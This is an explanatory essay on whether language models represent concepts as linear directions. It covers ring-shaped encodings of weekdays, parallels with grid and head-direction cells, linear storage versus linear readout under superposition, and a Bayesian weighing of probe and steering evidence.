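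Engels and colleagues call such a feature irreducible, meaning that no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into two independent features or two that never occur together. Latitude and longitude, by contrast, could be two separate features. A ring is linear in the sense that it lies in a plane, but it is a counterexample to the claim that every concept has a single direction.

They also tested whether models use the ring, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They fitted readouts of the ring's two coordinates, moved the day to another point on the ring, and set the rest of the activations to their average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations. But a ring can be present without helping a model do the task. GPT-2 also had rings, yet it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, when guessing would give 7.

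Even a model that does the task well may not use the circle to do the arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B computes "six months after August" by ordinary base-10 addition, then converts the sum back to a position on the circle in its late layers. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, because changing the starting day on the circle would change the answer whatever method the model used to add.

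A ring of head directions is also continuous, since an animal can face any direction between two others. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that distances along a ring fitted to the days of the week tracked distances between the model's outputs, which might suggest that the days form a continuous ring too. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) by moving the activations around the ring at an early layer. The output changed in seven steps, barely changing near each day and changing quickly between days. It changed smoothly only when they intervened close to the output.

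They then looked for something that might fill the gaps, such as the time of day. In Llama-3.1-8B, moving halfway from one day to the next changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the same distance along a separate direction for "late" or "early" changed it by one to two hours. The time of day therefore has its own direction, almost at right angles to the ring.

Gupta and colleagues also checked nearly 33,000 excerpts of natural text ending in a day of the week. After they removed the shift that each context gave to all seven days, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them. This favours seven separate states arranged in a circle. Days are discrete, so continuous concepts such as colour might behave differently.

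Grid cells, which help animals track their position, are another possible parallel. Each one fires at many places that form a regular pattern across the floor. In one dimension, if the activity of a group of cells repeats every 50 cm, positions of 10 cm and 60 cm produce the same activity. Two linear readouts can recover where the animal is within one repeat, but no readout of this group can recover which repeat the animal is in. That requires cells with other spacings.

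*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) notes that a grid cell's firing resembles a sum of a few waves, and raises the question of whether its explanation of rings in language models might also apply to the brain. The explanation relies on the statistics of text. Neighbouring months appear in similar contexts, and the paper proves that such patterns produce circles in word embeddings. Head-direction cells form a ring because directions themselves form a circle, whereas a language model can form a ring of months because of how people write about the calendar. Finding the same shape in both systems is therefore weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

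### Storing features and reading them

The word "linear" can refer to how a network stores features or to how a later stage reads them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that these are different requirements. Storage is linear if the activations are a sum of vectors, one for each feature, multiplied by the features' strengths:

**x** = z₁**a**₁ + z₂**a**₂ + … + zₘ**a**ₘ

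Reading is linear if a weighted sum **b**ᵢ·**x** recovers each strength zᵢ to within a small error.

The difference matters because of superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). At most two are active at once, each with a strength between 0 and 1. If the first two are fully active, the activations are the sum of their directions, (0.5, 0.87).

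A nonlinear method can recover the features exactly, because only the first two can combine to give that point. But a linear readout along the first feature's direction gives 0.5 instead of 1, because the second feature interferes. No other choice of weights gets all three features right, since two dimensions can't provide three independent readings.

Garg and colleagues calculate how the number of neurons has to grow with m, the number of features, and k, the largest number active at once. For linearly stored features, classical results show that about k log(m/k) neurons are enough if any decoding method is allowed. If the decoding must also be linear, about k² log m are enough, and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. The table applies these formulas to a million features, using natural logarithms and setting the unknown constants to 1, so only the growth from one row to the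 next is meaningful.

| Features active at once | Enough for any reader | Necessary for linear readers | Enough for linear readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,382 |
| 20 | 216 | 1,445 | 5,526 |

Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the number of neurons the best nonlinear reader needs, but nearly triples or quadruples the number linear readers need. The total number of features matters much less, since going from a million to a trillion only doubles the last column. A network can therefore store an enormous number of linearly readable features, as long as few are active at once. Nearly the same limit applies when each readout has a threshold.

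The result also distinguishes a feature's storage vector (what neuroscientists call the coding direction) from its readout weights. Two features can have similar storage vectors and still be readable, as long as each feature's readout is nearly at right angles to the *other* features' storage vectors. The angle between two features' storage vectors therefore doesn't show whether their readouts will interfere.

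When we compare brains with language models, a reason to expect linear reading isn't automatically a reason to expect linear storage, or the reverse. Downstream units take weighted sums, which is a reason to expect linear reading, at least for features the next stage needs immediately. But a transformer has many layers, so it could also store features linearly and separate them over several steps. A simple probe might then miss a feature that the model uses.

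Whether language models use superposition is still uncertain. Barez and colleagues note that single units often respond to several unrelated concepts, as expected under superposition, but this can also happen when a network has enough units to give each feature its own.

### An update from even odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare these kinds of evidence. Suppose we think it is equally likely that a particular concept has a single direction in a model's activations and that it doesn't. If a result has probability p in the first case and q in the second, seeing it raises our belief from 0.5 to

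p / (p + q)

The probabilities in the table are invented, but their order reflects the evidence above.

| Test of the model | Chance of success if there is a direction | Chance if there isn't | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear probe works on held-out examples | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| The probe transfers to new conditions | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
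| A push along the direction has the predicted effect, and control pushes don't | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A successful probe is only weak evidence that a model represents a concept as a direction, because the probe would probably have succeeded even without one. Probes succeed on untrained networks, and the seven probes for the days of the week would succeed even if the model arranged the days in a ring. A failed probe is more informative, because failure is twice as likely when there is no direction as when there is one.

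A probe is less likely to transfer to new conditions by chance than to succeed on the conditions it was trained on, which is why cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) identified the trained variables in the digit network when ordinary probes did not. The causal test, in which researchers add a vector to the network's activations, is the most informative, but only if they try it from several starting points. If the days of the week lie on a ring, the vector that moves Monday to Tuesday will not move Thursday to Friday.

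We can't simply multiply the three results together, because they often share the same data and the same fitted direction.

Evidence of a linear code in the brain belongs in the first row at best. Monkeys' frontal cortex would have the same code for context whether or not a language model had a direction for, say, sarcasm, so finding that code should leave the probability we assign to such a direction close to 0.5.

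The brain evidence would be a stronger reason to expect linear concepts in language models if the concepts that are linear in the brain also tended to be linear in models. Researchers could test this by taking 50 concepts, measuring how well a readout of each one transfers between contexts in recordings from people and in a language model, and checking whether the same concepts transfer well in both. If they did, good transfer in the brain would be a reason to expect the model to have a direction for that concept.
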